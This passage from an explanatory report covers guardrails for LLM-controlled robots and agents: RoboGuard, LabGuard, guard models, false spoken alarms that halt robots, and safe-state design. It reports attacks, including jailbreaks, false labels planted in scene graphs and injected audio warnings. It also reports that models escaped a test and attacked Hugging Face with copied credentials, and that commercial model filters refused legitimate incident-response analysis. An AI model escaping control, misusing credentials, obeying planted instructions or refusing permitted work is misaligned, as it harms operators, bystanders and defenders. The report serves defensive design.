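The researchers also tried two guard models that developers use to flag harmful text. Llama Guard 3 flagged none of 28 commands whose safety depended on the machine's state. Granite Guardian 3 flagged 12 of them, but it also flagged 26 of 49 commands that would be harmless under normal conditions. Neither guard received the state, so the flags can't have been based on it.

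The proof covers every text-only guard that must answer yes or no. The model scores are much narrower evidence, because the authors wrote the test themselves and larger models would probably do better once they have the state. A text-only guard can also decline to decide and pass the command on, an option the test didn't offer.

A short program that applied the rules directly got all 15 pairs right, which was guaranteed because the same rules defined the correct answers. For a machine with written rules, there is therefore little reason to let a language model make the final decision. But the program needs true state values. Taukoor and colleagues require these to come from a validated source, so a message that the curtain is clear isn't enough. The state must also not change between the check and the action. All the values in their test were correct, complete and current, and they didn't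 examine what happens when one is stale or false.

### How RoboGuard applies general rules to a particular scene

An industrial machine has a fixed list of variables, so its designers can write exact rules in advance. A robot that moves among people and unfamiliar objects needs more general rules, such as "do not block emergency exits". Something then has to work out what those rules mean in a particular building.

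RoboGuard, a guardrail that Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, introduced, gives this job to a language model that is separate from the one planning the robot's actions. It writes its rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must always, never or eventually happen. In the warehouse, it would work roughly like this:

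1. Before the robot starts, its operators supply general safety rules and a description of the robot. One rule might be to keep flammable goods away from ignition sources.
2. While it works, the robot maintains a scene graph, a list of the places and objects it has found and how they connect. The graph might contain a solvent drum and a row of battery chargers.
3. The separate language model reads the rules and the graph, reasons about how the rules apply, and writes constraints such as *always (carrying solvent → not unloading at the chargers)*.
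4. Ordinary software turns the constraints into an automaton, a small machine that follows the plan step by step and detects when a step would break a constraint.
5. If the plan breaks one, the software looks for a plan that obeys every constraint and departs as little as possible from what the user asked for.

A guard like this could stop the solvent delivery that the braking controller permits. It would not need a specific rule about solvent and chargers, because the language model applies the general rule to the objects in the scene.

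The researchers tested RoboGuard in simulation and on a real robot. They used jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model ignore its safety training, to get the planning model to do things such as harm people or block emergency exits. They also gave it harmless tasks to see whether the guardrail got in the way. According to the project page for *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (2026), the robot carried out over 92% of the unsafe plans without RoboGuard and below 3% with it, and performance on safe plans did not suffer. The researchers also describe RoboGuard as robust against adaptive attacks, which are tailored to the defence.

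These are good results against an attacker who controls the user's prompt. RoboGuard hides the prompt from the model that writes the constraints, so this attacker can't give that model instructions. The researchers call the model the "root of trust". The safety argument depends on it, just as the braking argument depends on the controller, and also on the operators' rules and an accurate scene graph.

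In a warehouse that strangers can enter, the weakest of these assumptions is that the scene graph is accurate. If a false label makes the robot's vision system record the drum as water, nothing leads the language model to write the constraint about solvent. The automaton then correctly finds that the plan breaks no rule. If the graph includes text from signs and labels, an attacker might also be able to put instructions in it for the model that RoboGuard is meant to protect. The jailbreak tests provide little evidence about either attack because they targeted the prompt, not the scene.

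### How LabGuard compiles rules in advance

*LabGuard* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) also starts from rules in ordinary language, but its system interprets each rule before the robot moves. A language model translates a sentence from a laboratory manual into a fixed set of fields: the type of hazard, the substances, the actions it applies to, the condition to check, the severity and the response. For a rule against mixing hydrochloric acid with bleach, the actions are pouring, transferring and mixing, and the response is to block. Software rejects translations that don't fit the format and compiles the others into checks. While the robot works, these checks compare each proposed action with the current contents, volume and temperature of each container, without using a language model.

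An engineer can therefore read the translated rules before anyone relies on them, which matters because the translations are often imperfect. On rules from sources the model hadn't seen in training, only 23.1% of the translated conditions exactly matched the ones human annotators wrote. This measure is strict, however, and equivalent conditions such as "temp > 80" and "80 < temp" can count as different.

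The researchers replayed 70 unsafe scenarios and 30 safe ones. Checks compiled from the model's translations caught 41 of the unsafe scenarios, and checks compiled from the human annotations caught 54. The other 16 involved hazards that the software had no way to express, such as the heat given off by a reaction, so even a perfect translation would have missed them. Even with the human annotations, the checks flagged four of the 30 safe scenarios as unsafe.

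The paper's headline result is that unsafe events fell from 39.5% with an untrained translator to 23.8% with the finished one. The robots had compiled checks in both cases, so the drop shows that better translation helps, but not how much safer LabGuard makes an unguarded robot.

All the experiments ran in simulation, and the main tests included no attacks. The simulator holds an exact record of what each beaker contains. A real laboratory robot would have to rely on a label or a stock record, and if someone put bleach in a bottle labelled "water", LabGuard's check would pass. RoboGuard and LabGuard differ in when a language model interprets the rules, but both need a true description of the scene.

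### Does a guard have to share the agent's attack surface?

These examples suggest a general argument against outside guards for agents with open-ended tasks:

1. To protect an agent with open-ended tasks, a guard has to judge what an action means in its setting, such as whether a delivery is dangerous or a payment is fraudulent.
2. That meaning comes partly from untrusted content, such as labels, messages and web pages.
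3. Untrusted content can mislead whatever interprets it.

If all three premises hold, the guard shares at least part of the agent's attack surface, even if it runs on a separate computer.

Physical limits are an exception to the premise about meaning. The braking controller protects a person without information about who they are or why the robot is there. *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (2026) describes a similar filter called VLSA, which keeps a robot from colliding with objects by using control barrier functions, mathematical conditions that keep a system within a safe set of states. Such filters work for any task, however open-ended, but only against harms that designers can define in terms of position, speed, force or temperature.

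The position paper *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* calls this action safety and distinguishes it from decision safety, which is whether an action is appropriate in its context. The argument about shared attack surfaces applies to decision safety, but even there designers can sometimes replace a judgement of meaning with a physical limit. For example, a rule that no robot may unload anything within five metres of the chargers would prevent the solvent delivery whatever the drum's label said, though it would also prevent some harmless deliveries.

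Authenticated data weakens the premise about untrusted content. The guard can look up a drum's contents in the supplier's signed record, and locate the fire exits from the building plan instead of from signs on the wall. A signed record can still be false, and someone still has to check that the drum is the one in the record. But the attacker now has to deceive or bribe the supplier, or swap drums, which is harder than printing a label. The approach fails when the robot meets something that nobody has registered, such as a bag left in an aisle. People usually call tasks "open-ended" when they expose a robot to many such things.

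Content can mislead its interpreter by giving it false information or by taking control of it. A barcode reader that accepts only an eight-digit number can receive the wrong number, but no barcode can make it approve a delivery. A language model that reads the whole label might follow instructions printed on it. Restricting a robot's task makes narrow readers possible, since a robot that handles 500 registered products only needs to identify which one it is carrying. CaMeL similarly limits what its quarantined model can pass on. These limits don't prevent misinformation, although using two different kinds of reading, such as a barcode and a weight, makes it harder.

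The argument is therefore strongest for tasks in which the guard must judge the untrusted text itself, such as deciding whether a customer's unusual delivery instructions are reasonable. The guard has to read those instructions, and it can't determine whether they make sense from a physical limit or a signature. The argument doesn't show that every guard is as exposed as the agent.

Even then, an attack that misleads the agent won't necessarily mislead the guard. The attacker needs content that makes the agent propose a harmful action and the guard approve it. That may be much harder, but different safeguards often miss the same things, as the earlier comparison of human reviewers and classifiers showed. An attacker can also search for content that deceives both.

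### The case for learned guards and robust models

For tasks like these, developers have to rely partly on learned guards, which judge actions from training instead of fixed rules, and on making the agent itself harder to mislead. A guarantee that covers a short list of rules does not cover harms outside the list, which is why LabGuard's human-annotated rules missed 16 of 70 unsafe scenarios. A learned guard may recognise a danger that the rules' authors did not foresee. Making the agent harder to mislead helps even where every outside check fails, because an agent that recognises a forged note as suspicious does not propose the harmful delivery.

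Anthropic's 2026 results, described earlier, support this case. Its newer models resist prompt injection much better than its older ones, and in browser tests its safeguards stopped the attacks in every scenario where the model alone had failed. RoboGuard's low rate of unsafe plans also depends on a language model interpreting rules well.

The main objection to a learned guard is that it has no guarantee anyone could check. Engineers can examine every state of a small automaton, but they can only measure how often a learned guard fails on the attacks they try. The next attacker may try something else, as Rehberger did with Claude Code. A new version of the model may also fail where the old one succeeded, so engineers have to repeat the measurements.

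Even the purpose of a learned guard can be unclear. *Targeting World Models to Compromise Robot Learning Pipelines* (2026) tested the guard models supplied with Cosmos-Predict 2.5, a world model that can generate demonstrations for training robots. In preliminary tests, the guards didn't flag the request "pick up the handgun" or detect the paper's own attacks. The researchers concluded that the guards were probably meant to prevent nonsensical videos rather than dangerous demonstrations. A warehouse operator who saw only the word "guardrail" in the product description could easily assume that the guards block dangerous demonstrations.

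Guards with proofs are also vulnerable to false inputs, because their guarantees hold only if the inputs are true. But engineers can list those inputs and protect each one with a separate wire, a signed record or an extra sensor. This is an advantage over learned guards, because engineers can't tell which details of a scene a learned guard's answer depends on.

Designers can still use a learned guard without basing a guarantee on it, if they allow it only to reject actions. Suppose the robot acts only when the braking controller, the authorisation check and the learned guard all accept. Even if an attacker completely deceives the guard, the other two checks still reject everything they would have rejected without it. The attacker might make the guard reject everything and stop the robot, which is a separate problem. Otherwise the guard can only reduce the number of harmful actions, so its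 designers don't need to know its exact failure rate.

This works only if nobody relaxes the other checks because the guard performs well. An operator might let the robot drive faster in aisles that the guard classifies as empty. The guard would then be part of the brake's trusted computing base, and a printed notice that made it misclassify an aisle could cause the robot to be moving faster when it encounters a person.

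## Safe states and safety functions triggered by an attacker

An attacker who deceives a guard into rejecting everything stops the robot without causing a collision or a theft. Stopping is safe only where the robot can stand without causing harm, and the attacker can control where it stops by choosing when to trigger the stop. Designers often accept such stops because they treat stopping as the safe response to doubt.

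### What a system does after a failure

Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2021) found that automotive researchers used terms such as "fail-operational" in conflicting ways. Their paper, *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, proposes definitions based on whether a system stays in a safe state after a fault, whether it still does its job, and how well. The term "fail-secure" comes from computer security, and the table's definition follows the *fail secure* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency.

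| Term | What the system does after a failure | Warehouse example |
|---|---|---|
| Fail-operational | Does its whole job safely | One scanner fails, and a second covers the same area |
| Fail-degraded | Does its job safely but less well | The remaining scanner has a shorter range, so the robot drives at half speed |
| Fail-safe | Stops its job and stays in a safe state | The brake springs shut when the power fails |
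| Fail-secure | Keeps attackers out, though the failure may still cause damage | The gate to the stockroom stays locked in a power cut |

The matching NIST glossary entry, *fail safe*, has the opposite exception, in that the system prevents damage but the failure may compromise security. For example, a fail-safe gate unlocks in a power cut so that staff can leave, but thieves can then enter. This is one of several conflicts between safety and security requirements.

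Stolte and colleagues apply the terms fail-safe, fail-operational and fail-degraded to a particular combination of faults, not to a system as a whole. In their example, two motors steer a car electronically. If one fails and goes limp, that motor is fail-safe. The steering is fail-operational if the other motor can supply the full force, and fail-degraded if it can supply only enough to drive safely. A label for the whole system is wrong if the designers didn't cover even one combination. Such a combination may be very unlikely by chance, but an attacker can look for it and cause it.

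They also distinguish a safe state from a minimal risk condition, which is the state an automated vehicle enters when it can't finish its trip. That condition may be the best the vehicle can reach and still be unacceptably risky. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) applies the same distinction to remotely driven vehicles that lose their connection.

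### When stopping is dangerous

Suppose smoke interferes with the warehouse robot's scanner while the robot is crossing in front of a fire exit. The braking controller can't rule out an obstacle, so it stops the robot in the way of people trying to leave. An attacker could cause the same stop with false laser data, which can create "ghost" obstacles (Huang et al.).

The robot could have a degraded mode in which it slowly moves clear of the exit and stops if its bumper touches anything. A simpler precaution is to let it enter the area only when it has a clear way out, as careful drivers do at a junction. In the Simplex design, a state would then count as recoverable only if the robot could stop in time and in a harmless place.

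In *Impact of security on safety*, Bloomfield, Bishop and Fletcher found a similar problem in a self-driving research vehicle. Their hazard analysis showed that an attacker who could falsify data sent to the vehicle's planner might trigger the emergency brake at a chosen moment, such as when the vehicle is in the middle of a junction.

Waymo's driverless taxis caused this kind of trouble in December 2025 without any attack. A power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. The taxis treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), they sometimes request a confirmation check first. They crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but so many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed, and the delays added to the congestion.

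AP's *Waymos Caused Chaos During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reports that some cars stopped in the middle of intersections. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) points out that hundreds of stationary taxis could block emergency crews in an earthquake or fire. A commentary from Stanford CIS, a law school centre that studies technology, adds that some taxis were blocking others, so clearing a street may require moving them in a particular order. Waiting for confirmation was not reasonable for the fleet as a whole, though it may have been for each car alone.

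A pump that cools a chemical reactor cannot safely be turned off while the reactor is hot. If the guard detects a command that may be false, it should keep the pump at a fixed speed set on site and ignore network commands. The plant also needs a standby pump, because cooling has to be fail-operational.

### A safe state for a software agent

An agent that pays a supplier might reserve the money, send it and then mark the invoice as paid. If the agent halts after sending the money but before marking the invoice, the next agent may pay again. An attacker who can trigger a halt can time it to do the most harm, so designers should check what happens if the agent halts after each step.

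Open Security Architecture's *SC-24 Fail in Known State* reproduces a general security control that covers part of this problem. The control has an organisation choose the state a system must enter when it fails and the information the system must preserve. For an agent with real authority, designers need to provide at least four things.

The agent's steps should be reversible where possible. Databases can group changes into a transaction, which is undone if the agent stops before finishing it. A payment to another company can't be undone this way, so it should come last, after every check, and the designers should arrange a way to request a refund. Some services can also simulate an action before carrying it out. Even the agent that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 used this feature for every destructive command it sent to the company's cloud services, according to an employee quoted by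 Forlini (2026) in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*.

Someone must also be able to revoke the agent's credentials, because ending a program doesn't cancel passwords or access tokens that it has copied elsewhere. The Hugging Face attacker worked through many short-lived virtual workspaces, so shutting down one of them would have achieved little. Its activity at Hugging Face ended on 13 July. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI, whose models had escaped from a test, started revoking affected credentials on 19 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the company's credentials, which Hugging Face had already revoked.

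Revoking an agent's credentials too early can cause damage, because the agent may need them to undo a half-finished task. A separate, simple program with its own limited credentials can undo the task instead. It needs a consistent record of what the agent planned and what it completed, stored where the agent can't alter it. If each payment has a unique number, the program can check with the bank whether that payment went through.

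Finally, a person has to be available to take over, with the authority to settle whatever the program can't. Waymo's backlog shows why designers should plan for many agents needing help at once. An attacker who stops 200 agents together may leave most of them waiting for hours, so each one must be safe to leave halted.

### Alarms that anyone can raise

In August 2023, unauthorised radio signals stopped about 20 trains in Poland, as reported in Gizmodo's *Poland’s Railways Halted by a Simple Radio Hack*. The trains' emergency stop worked as designed, but it could not check who had sent the signal. Service resumed within hours.

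An alarm that anyone can raise is useful because the person who notices a danger may have no official role. Adding authentication seems the obvious defence against attackers, but it could also block that person's warning. A reader commenting under Schneier (2023), *Remotely Stopping Polish Trains*, recalled *The Railway Children*, in which children wave a red flag to stop a train and prevent a disaster.

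Robots that use language models to act on speech have the same problem. *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-Controlled Robots* (Steinberg and Gal, April 2026) studies attackers who stop a robot by adding short, plausible safety warnings to what it hears. A denial-of-service attack makes a system unavailable to its users, and this one is "semantic" because it works through the meaning of the words. The attacker doesn't need access to the model or a specially optimised message, and a hidden loudspeaker could be enough.

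The researchers simulated a household robot. At each decision, a model received a picture of the room, a transcript from the robot's microphone and a task, and chose one of 25 actions. The models were Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 Nano, InternVL3.5 38B and Qwen3-VL 32B. The researchers tested 15 false alarms and seven versions of the model's standing instructions, including a baseline with no defenses.

They counted complete stops and also measured a broader disruption success rate, the share of trials in which the robot stopped, called a person needlessly or merely acknowledged the alarm instead of getting on with its task. The table gives averages over the four models for the five most effective alarms.

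| Instruction about spoken alarms | Complete stops | Any disruption |
|---|---|---|
| Trust them (baseline) | 68% | 72% |
| Accept only registered voices | 58% | 70% |
| Check them against the camera | 31% | 50% |
| Be cautious and ask the operator, but don't stop | 24% | 53% |
| Reason through four checks before stopping | 22% | 42% |
| Ignore them | 12% | 41% |
| Require three alarms within five seconds | 9% | 41% |

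The voice instruction barely helped because a written transcript contains no voice for the model to recognise. The instruction to ignore alarms prevented most complete stops, but Qwen then acknowledged the alarm and did nothing else in 88% of trials.

Qwen's total disruption rate under that instruction was 98%, but this was only 31.5 percentage points higher than without an attack, so the instruction itself seems to have made the model unreliable. Gemini's rate under the same instruction was 5%.

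Ignoring alarms also made the robots ignore real hazards. Each of the four models responded to fewer than 7% of these hazards, and GPT-5 Nano responded to 0.6%. The proof about text-only guards applies here too. When a true warning and a false one give the model identical input, an instruction that makes it less likely to obey the false warning reduces its chance of obeying the true one by the same amount.

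A camera can help a robot recognize a false alarm only when the reported hazard would be visible to the camera. False alarms about visible hazards rarely stopped the robots, but one about a hazard hidden from the camera stopped them more often.

Combining different alarms made the attack more effective. In a separate test with the six most effective alarms, a single alarm stopped the robots 62% of the time on average. Three copies of the same alarm stopped them 53% of the time, and three different alarms 91%. Steinberg and Gal hypothesize that the models treat different warnings as independent evidence of one emergency, though they didn't examine the models' internal workings. That reasoning would be sound if the warnings came from separate sensors, but here they all came from the same attacker.

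Removing safety training doesn't fix the weakness either. A version of Qwen without safety training stopped in 14.5% of trials, compared with 13.8% for the original. The difference is small, so the weakness probably comes from the model's general tendency to follow instructions.

The experiments involved no physical robots, and newer models may weigh warnings better. Changing how information reaches the model seems more promising than changing its instructions. False alarms stopped the robots 2% to 4% of the time when operators gave orders through a separate text channel, compared with 5% to 14% when the orders were audio, like the alarms. These figures are lower than those in the table because they include all 15 alarms and all seven instructions.

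The warehouse robot has an advantage over the simulated one, because its braking controller stops for people however the agent interprets an alarm. Spoken warnings matter for dangers that the scanner can't detect, such as a leaking drum or a shelf about to fall.

### How retrying defeats a good alarm filter

Suppose engineers build a detector that accepts only 5% of false alarms. If attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 succeeds is

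1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92.

To keep that chance down to 5%, the detector could accept only about 0.1% of false alarms.

Each successful attack also interrupts the robot's work, and the attacker can repeat it. If a detector correctly rejects 95% of false alarms and the attacker raises one every minute while the robot is running, the robot works for 20 minutes on average before it stops. If staff then need ten minutes to inspect and restart it, the robot loses a third of its working time.

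Real attempts usually aren't independent, as the prompt injection tests showed. If the 5% means that one alarm in 20 always works, an attacker can keep using that alarm after finding it.

### Remedies and the emergencies they could delay

| Remedy | Effect on false alarms | Real emergency it could delay |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticated alarms | The robot obeys only registered people and devices | A visitor without a badge sees a leaking drum |
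| Independent confirmation | The robot stops only if a second source agrees | Someone calls for help from a place the cameras can't see |
| Slowing before stopping | A false alarm costs speed but doesn't halt the robot | A wheel is already on someone's foot |
| Rate limits | The robot ignores alarms above a set number per hour | A fire starts after false alarms have used up the limit |

Authentication prevents strangers from raising alarms, but it needs equipment that can fail, and an attacker who can't forge an alarm may still be able to cut the radio link. Trains using GSM-R, a newer railway radio system, also brake if they lose its signal, according to a commentator quoted in Industrial Cyber's *Cyber hackers target Polish rail network, cause operational disruptions*. One GSM-R control point serves many more trains than a single false stop signal can reach. ThaiCERT's *GSM-R Railway Communication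 System Outage Across Germany Causes Widespread Train Service Suspension* describes a failure that halted local and long-distance trains. Deutsche Bahn took about 90 minutes to identify the cause.

Requiring confirmation before a robot stops reduces false stops but makes it miss more real emergencies. If two independent detectors each accept 5% of false alarms and the robot stops only when both agree, it accepts 0.25% of them, and an attacker who tries 50 times has about a 12% chance of succeeding at least once. But if each detector recognises 95% of real emergencies, both recognise only about 90%, so the robot misses nearly twice as many as it would with one detector. These figures also assume that one attacker can't reach both detectors. If a person provides the confirmation, the queue of requests may be longest in a real disaster, as it was for Waymo.

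Slowing a robot instead of stopping it sacrifices little safety at first. The robot in the braking example travels at 2 m/s and needs 1.4 m to stop. If it brakes at full strength to 0.5 m/s, it covers 1.34 m, just as it would on the way to a complete stop. It could then stop within another 6 cm. If it instead continues at 0.5 m/s while it waits for confirmation, it travels 1.5 m in three seconds, which could badly injure someone trapped under it. An attacker who keeps raising alarms can also hold it at a quarter of its normal speed.

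A rate limit prevents the attacker from making 50 attempts. If it allows five an hour, the attacker has a 23% chance of at least one success each hour against the 5% detector. But the attacker can deliberately use up the limit so that the robot ignores real warnings. A separate limit for each source is safer than one for the whole building, although it works only if the robot can distinguish between sources.

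In the warehouse, it is probably best to let any spoken alarm slow the robot at once, but to require authentication or confirmation before the robot stops completely. The scanner must still be able to trigger the brake immediately, without authentication or confirmation. The robot should also have a stop button that anyone nearby can press. A prankster could misuse the button, but only by standing next to the robot, whereas the false signals in Poland stopped trains at a distance.

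### The safety filters that blocked Hugging Face

AI companies add filters to their models to block requests that might help someone break into a computer. In July 2026, these filters hindered a company that was under attack.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an intrusion by an autonomous AI agent that left a log of more than 17,000 events. To reconstruct the agent's actions, the company's staff submitted large numbers of real attack commands to leading commercial models. The providers' filters blocked these requests because they couldn't distinguish investigators from attackers. Forlini identifies the models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. According to Hugging Face's later technical account, quoted by PromptArmor, the filters treated analysing an attack method as equivalent to using it.

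Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai whose weights anyone can download, and ran it on its own computers. Its staff finished the analysis in hours, when it would usually take days. Running the model locally also kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials in the log inside the company.

The filters acted where there was no misuse to prevent. This is the same kind of error as false activation, though not false activation in the strict sense, because nobody set them off on purpose. The attacker faced no such obstacle. OpenAI (2026) says its models had reduced refusals and ran without the usual production filters because the test was meant to measure their full abilities.

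Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Fortune (2026) that defenders can't have tools "refusing to examine malicious payloads" during an incident, and argued for open models. His company's business depends on such models, which anyone can use to attack as well as defend. The company was more cautious in its disclosure. It wrote that the episode is not an argument against safety measures on commercial models, and advised defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready on their own computers before an incident.

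Providers can also verify who is making a request, which is like authenticating an alarm. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its trusted access programme after the attack. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) now includes a level of access that covers incident response. Anthropic aims to decide on applications within two days, though approved users may still find some legitimate work blocked. The intrusion at Hugging Face lasted from 9 to 13 July, so a company that applied on the first day could have waited half that time for a decision.

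## How safety and security requirements depend on each other and conflict

A stockroom gate that unlocks in a power cut lets staff out but may also let thieves in. The safety and security requirements are both reasonable, but this gate can't meet both. Other safety and security requirements support each other or are independent. Designers have to work out how the two requirements are related before they can settle either one.

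### Four relations

Researchers usually sort these cases into four relations. *A Model-based Approach to Interdependency between Safety and Security in ICS* (Li and Hankin, 2015) takes them from a 2010 paper by Piètre-Cambacédès and Bouissou, and a later survey by Kriaa and colleagues also uses them. *Model-based Safety and Security Co-analysis* (Kolb, Nicoletti and colleagues, 2021) compares 14 modelling methods by how well each can represent the four relations.

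| Relation | Meaning | Warehouse example |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional dependency | One requirement holds only if the other does | The robot brakes in time only if nobody can tamper with its braking setting |
| Mutual reinforcement | Meeting one requirement helps to meet the other | An authentication code on scanner readings exposes forged readings and also corrupted ones |
| Antagonism | Meeting one requirement makes the other harder to meet | Security engineers want to fix a flaw in the controller today, and safety engineers want six weeks to test the fix |
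| Independence | Neither requirement affects the other | Technicians inspect the brake pads, and the office encrypts customers' addresses |

Security can also depend on safety. If a battery catches fire, safety alarms may fill the operators' screens and cause them to miss a warning about a strange login. Detecting the intruder then depends on the design of the fire alarms.

A safety measure can also affect security, which is easy to overlook. A second scanner of the same model takes over when the first one breaks, but IET's *Cyber Security and Safety* (2020), a code of practice from a British engineering institution, warns that redundant equipment may simply enlarge the attack surface.

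The relation can also change with the situation. *Towards Interdependent Safety Security Assessments using Bowties* (2022) uses bowties, diagrams that join a tree of an event's causes to a tree of its consequences. It reports that the same events interact very differently from one scenario to another. In the warehouse, the physical key that protects the braking setting normally helps safety. But if a spill halves the braking strength while the only person with the key is at home, staff can't correct the setting and have to park the robot.

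### Conflicts between controls

The IET's code uses the cockpit door to illustrate antagonism between safety and security requirements. Airlines put two pilots on the flight deck partly so that one can take over if the other falls ill. After the September 2001 hijackings, they also fitted intruder-resistant doors that the crew can keep locked from inside. In 2015 a suicidal co-pilot locked the captain out of an Airbus A320 and flew it into the ground. New safety controls then required two crew members on the flight deck at all times, although pilots had deliberately crashed aircraft before with a second person present. Another proposal was to control the door from the ground, but concerns about the technology and cyber attacks counted against it.

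IET points out that safety and security had the same objective here, to protect the passengers, and that only the controls conflicted. Designers may therefore be able to resolve the conflict by finding a different control that meets the same objective.

Safety and security requirements often conflict over urgent patches to equipment like the braking controller. Suppose researchers find a flaw in the software that handles its network messages. The security team wants to install the fix before attackers learn of the flaw. The safety team first wants to repeat the analysis and tests that support the controller's certificate, because a hurried change could stop the brake from working. Safety equipment often stays in service for decades, so the people who designed it may have left long ago.

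Safety teams have reason to worry that a security patch can disable a safety function. Li and Hankin describe a hypothetical pipeline whose pump and valve must shut off when a sensor detects abnormal pressure. If an attacker jams the connections that normally carry the shutdown signal, a fallback shuts the equipment off anyway. In one of their scenarios, a security patch accidentally blocks the fallback, so the equipment fails to shut off during an attack the pipeline could otherwise have survived.

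While the safety team tests the patch, the warehouse staff could disconnect the controller from the network and run the robot slowly or not at all. It is better to separate the network software from the braking program earlier, when the designers choose the hardware. If the network software runs on its own chip and can pass only a speed and a steering angle to the braking program, the security team can patch the network software without touching that program. They still have to check that the patched chip sends its messages on time.

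Login checks also conflict with emergency access. Kolb and colleagues mention passwords that protect patients' medical data but hinder access in an emergency. If the robot has stopped with a wheel on someone's foot, a stop button doesn't help, and a rescuer shouldn't need a technician's password to release the brake. The designers could fit a lever that cuts power to the motors and frees the wheels, so that anyone can push the robot away. A thief could also use the lever to push the robot away, but couldn't use it to drive the robot at someone.

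Some conflicts are less obvious because each measure works as intended. Encryption takes time, for example. Suppose encrypting the link between the scanner and the controller delays each reading by 0.05 s, and nobody tells the safety engineer. The controller still allows for a reaction time of 0.2 s, so it starts to react 1.4 m from a stationary obstacle. At 2 m/s the robot now covers 0.5 m before it begins to slow, which leaves 0.9 m for braking when it needs 1.0 m. It hits the obstacle at

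√(2² − 2 × 2 × 0.9) ≈ 0.6 m/s.

The remedy is simple once the safety engineer has the new figure, because the controller only has to start braking 10 cm earlier.

### Modelling a conflict

Engineers can draw some conflicts between safety and security as trees. A fault tree works back from a failure to its causes, joined by AND and OR gates. In the example Kolb and colleagues use, an AND gate joins "fire" and "door locked", because a person is trapped only when both are true. An attack tree works back from an attacker's goal in the same way. An intruder can walk in if the door is *not* locked. A combined tree can show the conflict by connecting the "door locked" event to both branches and reversing the connection to the attack branch.

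Combining the numbers is harder because the two kinds of tree treat an OR gate differently. Suppose either of two independent events, with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.2, is enough to cause the top event. In a fault tree, the top event's probability is the chance that at least one of them occurs, which is 0.1 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.28. In an attack tree, it is the larger value, 0.2, which assumes that the attacker tries only the route more likely to succeed. A single figure from a mixed tree is hard to interpret unless the analysts say which rule they used at each gate.

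Li and Hankin propose counting instead. Analysts write descriptions of safe and unsafe states of the system, and the safety degree of a design is

safety degree = safe descriptions it matches − unsafe descriptions it matches.

They calculate a security degree in the same way. A change that raises one degree and lowers the other is a conflict. Suppose encrypting the scanner link makes it match one more secure description and one fewer insecure one, but also the unsafe description "readings arrive late". The security degree rises by two and the safety degree falls by one, so the method flags the encryption. Every description counts equally, so the result would be the same if the unsafe description were about a dim warning lamp, and people still have to judge how much a conflict matters.

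Kolb and colleagues concluded that the interaction between safety and security is "still ill-understood". None of the 14 methods they surveyed added new ways to represent the interaction or new measures for analysing trade-offs. Most merged existing safety and security models.

### The security environment

One way to organise the work is to keep the two analyses apart. IEC's *Industrial-process measurement, control and automation* (2019), better known by its number, IEC TR 63069, is a technical report on using the IEC's safety and security standards together. It relies on a "security environment", in which all relevant security countermeasures are in place and effective. Ladkin (2019), in *IEC TR 63069*, a critic of the approach, reduces it to four steps:

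1. Security specialists assess the threats and choose countermeasures.
2. Those countermeasures make up the security environment.
3. Safety engineers analyse the hazards on the assumption that security is assured.
4. The rest of the development follows from their analysis.

For the robot, the security team would set up the firewall, signed updates and locked settings. The safety team would then calculate stopping distances and failure rates as if nobody could alter the controller.

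The case for separating safety and security work rests on differences between the fields. IET's code describes these differences but does not recommend that the fields work apart. The first difference is expertise. Security engineers think about what a malicious person might do, including steps that look irrational to a safety engineer. Safety engineers think about how a function could fail or be designed wrongly, and they have often been told to leave out malicious acts.

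Safety and security also differ in how quickly their risks can change. A safety analysis usually treats the likelihood of a cause as fixed unless the design or use of the equipment changes, and records of past failures help confirm it. The likelihood of an attack can jump as soon as someone publishes or sells a working method. If the safety analysis included every threat, the safety team might have to reopen it for each new attack tool, and the analysis of a controller built to last twenty years would never be finished. With a security environment around the controller, the security team can change a firewall rule in an afternoon without invalidating the safety analysis.

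### The security-informed view

Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud (2013) take the opposite view in *Security-Informed Safety: If It's Not Secure, It's Not Safe*. They argue that safety systems now use ordinary commercial hardware, software and network protocols, and that the "air gap" meant to isolate them from other networks often does not exist. Safety systems therefore operate in an open and hostile environment and must be secure to be safe.

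On this view, the hazards stay the same, but engineers have to reconsider how likely each one is to lead to an accident. They also have to consider more than the firewall. A laboratory may have tested one braking controller thoroughly, but the warehouse needs evidence that the delivered controller is equivalent and that nobody altered it on the way. The programs that build and check the controller's software might have been made to insert malicious code or hide a fault. Secrecy can also affect safety, because leaked design details may help an attacker plan. Attackers improve over time, so the warehouse may not be able to rely on the equipment for as long.

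Bloomfield and colleagues distinguish resilience to the threats that designers planned for from resilience to all others, including those the designers dismissed as not credible or never thought of. They consider the second kind much harder to achieve. A security environment addresses planned threats, whereas their approach also covers how the system adapts and recovers when one of its protections fails. They accept that this makes the work harder, and expect it to be difficult to show that security risks have been reduced as far as is reasonably practicable.

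### Ladkin's objections and the best reply

Ladkin's main objection is that nobody has to check whether the security environment is complete. He found nothing in the IEC's text to suggest that anyone should evaluate the threat assessment for completeness, yet it is reasonable to assume security only after some effort to ensure it. He prefers the approach of ETSI, a European standards body, which ties the security environment to an explicit list of threats and attackers. A safety engineer who reads such a list knows that threats missing from it may not be covered.

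The assumption can hide a large risk. Suppose the braking controller fails 1 time in 1,000 while the security environment holds, and every time once an attacker has disabled it. If it spends a fraction *b* of its working time disabled, and dangerous moments are spread evenly, its average failure rate is

(1 − b)/1,000 + b.

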